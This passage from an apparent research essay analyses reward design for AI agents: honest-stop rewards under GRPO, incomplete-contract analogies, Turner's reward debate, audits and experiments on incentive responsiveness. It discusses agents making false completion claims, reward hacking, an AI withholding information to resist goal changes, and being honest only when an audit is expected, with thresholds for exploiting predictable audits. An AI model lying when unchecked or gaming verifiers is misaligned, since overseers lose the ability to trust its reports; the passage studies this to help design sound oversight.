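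A fine therefore only widens the gap between the reward for a detected false claim and the other rewards. Rewards of −1 for a detected false claim, 0.3 for an honest stop and 1 for completion have the same effect as rewards of 0, 1.3 and 2. Deducting reward from the agent in advance, as the owner wanted to charge her builder, would not change its behaviour.

The constant must apply to every attempt. If the developer adds a bonus when the agent calls "finish" but not when it runs out of budget, she encourages every voluntary ending, including those where the agent falsely claims to have completed the task.

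Whether GRPO encourages an honest stop depends on how the other attempts went. Suppose completion earns 1, a detected false claim earns 0, and two of eight attempts end in honest stops. Their scores are:

| The other six attempts | Honest stop earns 0.3 | Honest stop earns 0.6 | Honest stop earns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six detected false claims | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Four completions, two detected false claims | −0.63 | −0.12 | +0.24 |
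| Six completions | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

An honest stop gets a positive score when its reward is higher than the group's average. So training encourages honest stops on tasks where most attempts fail and discourages them on tasks where most succeed, which is roughly what a developer wants.

Rescaling removes the effect of the reward's size in the first and last rows, where each group contains only two different rewards. Without rescaling, the last row would run from −0.53 to −0.15, so a larger reward for stopping would discourage stopping less.

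### Terms that nobody wrote down

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a contract that looks complete, in which one side delivers 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and the other pays $200. It has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten. A stopping reward needs terms for the equivalent of both cases. The hurricane corresponds to an impossible task, which calls for an honest stop, and the rotten peas correspond to a false completion.

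Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for the points it scored. The agent circled around targets that gave points and never finished the race. They argue that designers should plan for such gaps between the reward and the intended goal. People sometimes leave a contract open on purpose and renegotiate once they know more. A developer who expects to revise a reward after seeing how agents behave is doing something similar.

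If the owner could charge her builder, her best option would be to sell the work to the builder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI the true human objective, which nobody can write down. They suggest approximating that objective by adding broader measures to the reward. For example, a system that labels photographs on a social network could also earn reward for the size of the network or lose it for bad publicity. In the migration, the developer could include customer complaints from the following week. This would cover faults that no milestone describes, but the reward would arrive late and depend on much besides the agent's work.

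Their more speculative ideas concern an AI that plans around changes to its reward. It might withhold information if it expects people to use it to rewrite its goals. Its willingness to ask for human help could be a sign of good aims, because an AI whose aims differ from people's has more to lose from correction. But an AI could fake this by asking only about decisions where it expects people to agree with it. Likewise, a developer learns little from honest stops on tasks where the agent had nothing to gain by lying.

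### Does the agent pursue the reward?

The calculations so far assume that the agent tries to earn as much reward as possible. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that reward strengthens certain behaviour but does not necessarily become what the agent wants. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish away. If the robot later learns that the button controls its training, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about it.

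A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training can't distinguish between agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal, and agents that want to reach red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people care more about other things.

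In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent that understands the world well will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should increasingly favour reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may come to care about the task early on and then avoid experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden finds that plausible if reward and task differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if they often differ slightly. For example, when people rate an AI's answers, it can nearly always do a little better by working out what the raters will like.

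Most verifiers are closer to Finnveden's second case. The judges that accepted confident false claims offered a small advantage on many tasks rather than one rare opportunity. Turner also says the essay does not analyse language models, which learn from text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

Despite the objection, the calculations still hold if we read them as predictions of which behaviour training will strengthen. Turner still finds it useful to ask which policies would earn the most reward in training. The calculations are less reliable as predictions of what an agent will do in a new situation, where its behaviour depends on what it learned to care about.

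### Honest only when someone checks

An agent trained with audits might learn to be honest always, or only when it expects an audit. Suppose the developer audits half of all completion claims, audits detect 80 percent of false ones, there is no fine, and an honest stop earns 0.65. An agent that can't finish and can't tell which claims the developer will audit earns 0.60 on average by lying, so honesty is better. If it can tell, it does best by being honest when the developer will audit and lying otherwise, which earns 0.825 on average.

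The agent doesn't need to know for certain which episodes are audited. Audited episodes might use a different file layout or come from an easier set of tasks, which would let the agent guess. With these numbers, lying in the episodes that look unaudited raises its expected reward if its guesses are right more than 56 percent of the time. To prevent this, the developer must reach the required audit rate, here about 44 percent, within every kind of episode that the agent can distinguish. For this reason, Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes software that chooses audits at random, and argues that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games them.

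Random audits during training don't determine how the agent will behave afterwards. If every training episode might be audited, an agent that is always honest behaves the same way, and earns the same reward, as one that is honest only when it might be caught. This is the same problem as with the red object. The two agents behave differently only in situations they recognise as unchecked, such as working for a user who can't read code.

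No direct experiment supports this argument yet. The low rate of false claims in Advani's telecom conversations, where the customer could check the result, fits both kinds of agent. A developer could test for the difference by secretly auditing episodes that appear to have no verifier. Training on these audits would also reduce the reward for conditional honesty, but the agent might learn to recognize the audited episodes.

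### How models respond to contract terms

Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a learning contractor would find the best response to their contract. Most of their contractors were bandit algorithms rather than language models. These algorithms try different options and gradually favour those that earn more. Each was offered a new share of the value every round and had 2,000 rounds to learn when to use the cheaper of two language models and how many tokens to allow.

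| Models to choose between, on maths questions | Predicted share at which the contractor switches | Learned share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B or 3B | 37% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B or 7B | 73% | 82% |
| Gemma 4, E2B or E4B | 26% | 29% |

Sreenivas and Larson helped the algorithms by giving them inputs that matched the mathematical form of the solution. A simpler version without these inputs showed similar trends but took longer to learn.

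They then used three larger language models as the contractor, without training them. They prompted each model to maximise its profit and gave it the prices and its last 20 results. All three chose the more capable model more often as their share rose, but two chose it too often when their share was low. All three also used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. These models responded to the contract because the prompt made profit their task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would respond to a bonus while pursuing another task.

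Su tested something closer to that by adding a message to half of the runs saying that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on showing success. Nothing else changed, and no bonus existed. Across 60 office tasks, such as finding a meeting time, the success rate was 90.0 percent without the message and 86.7 percent with it, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). Agents solved nearly all of the tasks outside scheduling in every condition, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for a difference, and the test could have missed a moderate effect.

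Su explains the result with the proposition that a promise does not change an agent's best action if it changes neither what the agent can do nor what it receives. The promise could still affect what the agent believes, but it made no detectable difference here.

In a second comparison, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and had software check every answer and allow one retry. Success rose from 90 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su presents this as evidence that allocating resources improves results when words don't. But replacing a model with a stronger one doesn't test whether either model works harder for a reward.

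Su also proposes a measure of responsiveness called incentive elasticity. It is the percentage change in value per unit of cost divided by the percentage change in one term of the contract, with the other terms held fixed. In a simulation, the elasticity of the bonus was only 0.04, not clearly different from zero, while cutting the agent's permissions reduced value per unit of cost by three quarters. The simulated agents followed Su's own equations, so these results don't show how language models behave. A developer could use the same measure in training by changing only the reward for an honest stop and recording how often agents stop honestly, quit early or lie.

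Neither study changed a language model's weights. Sreenivas and Larson's bandit algorithms come closest to training because they learned from the rewards they received. But they had only 42 combinations of model and budget to try, while a language-model agent has so many possible actions that it may never try stopping honestly.
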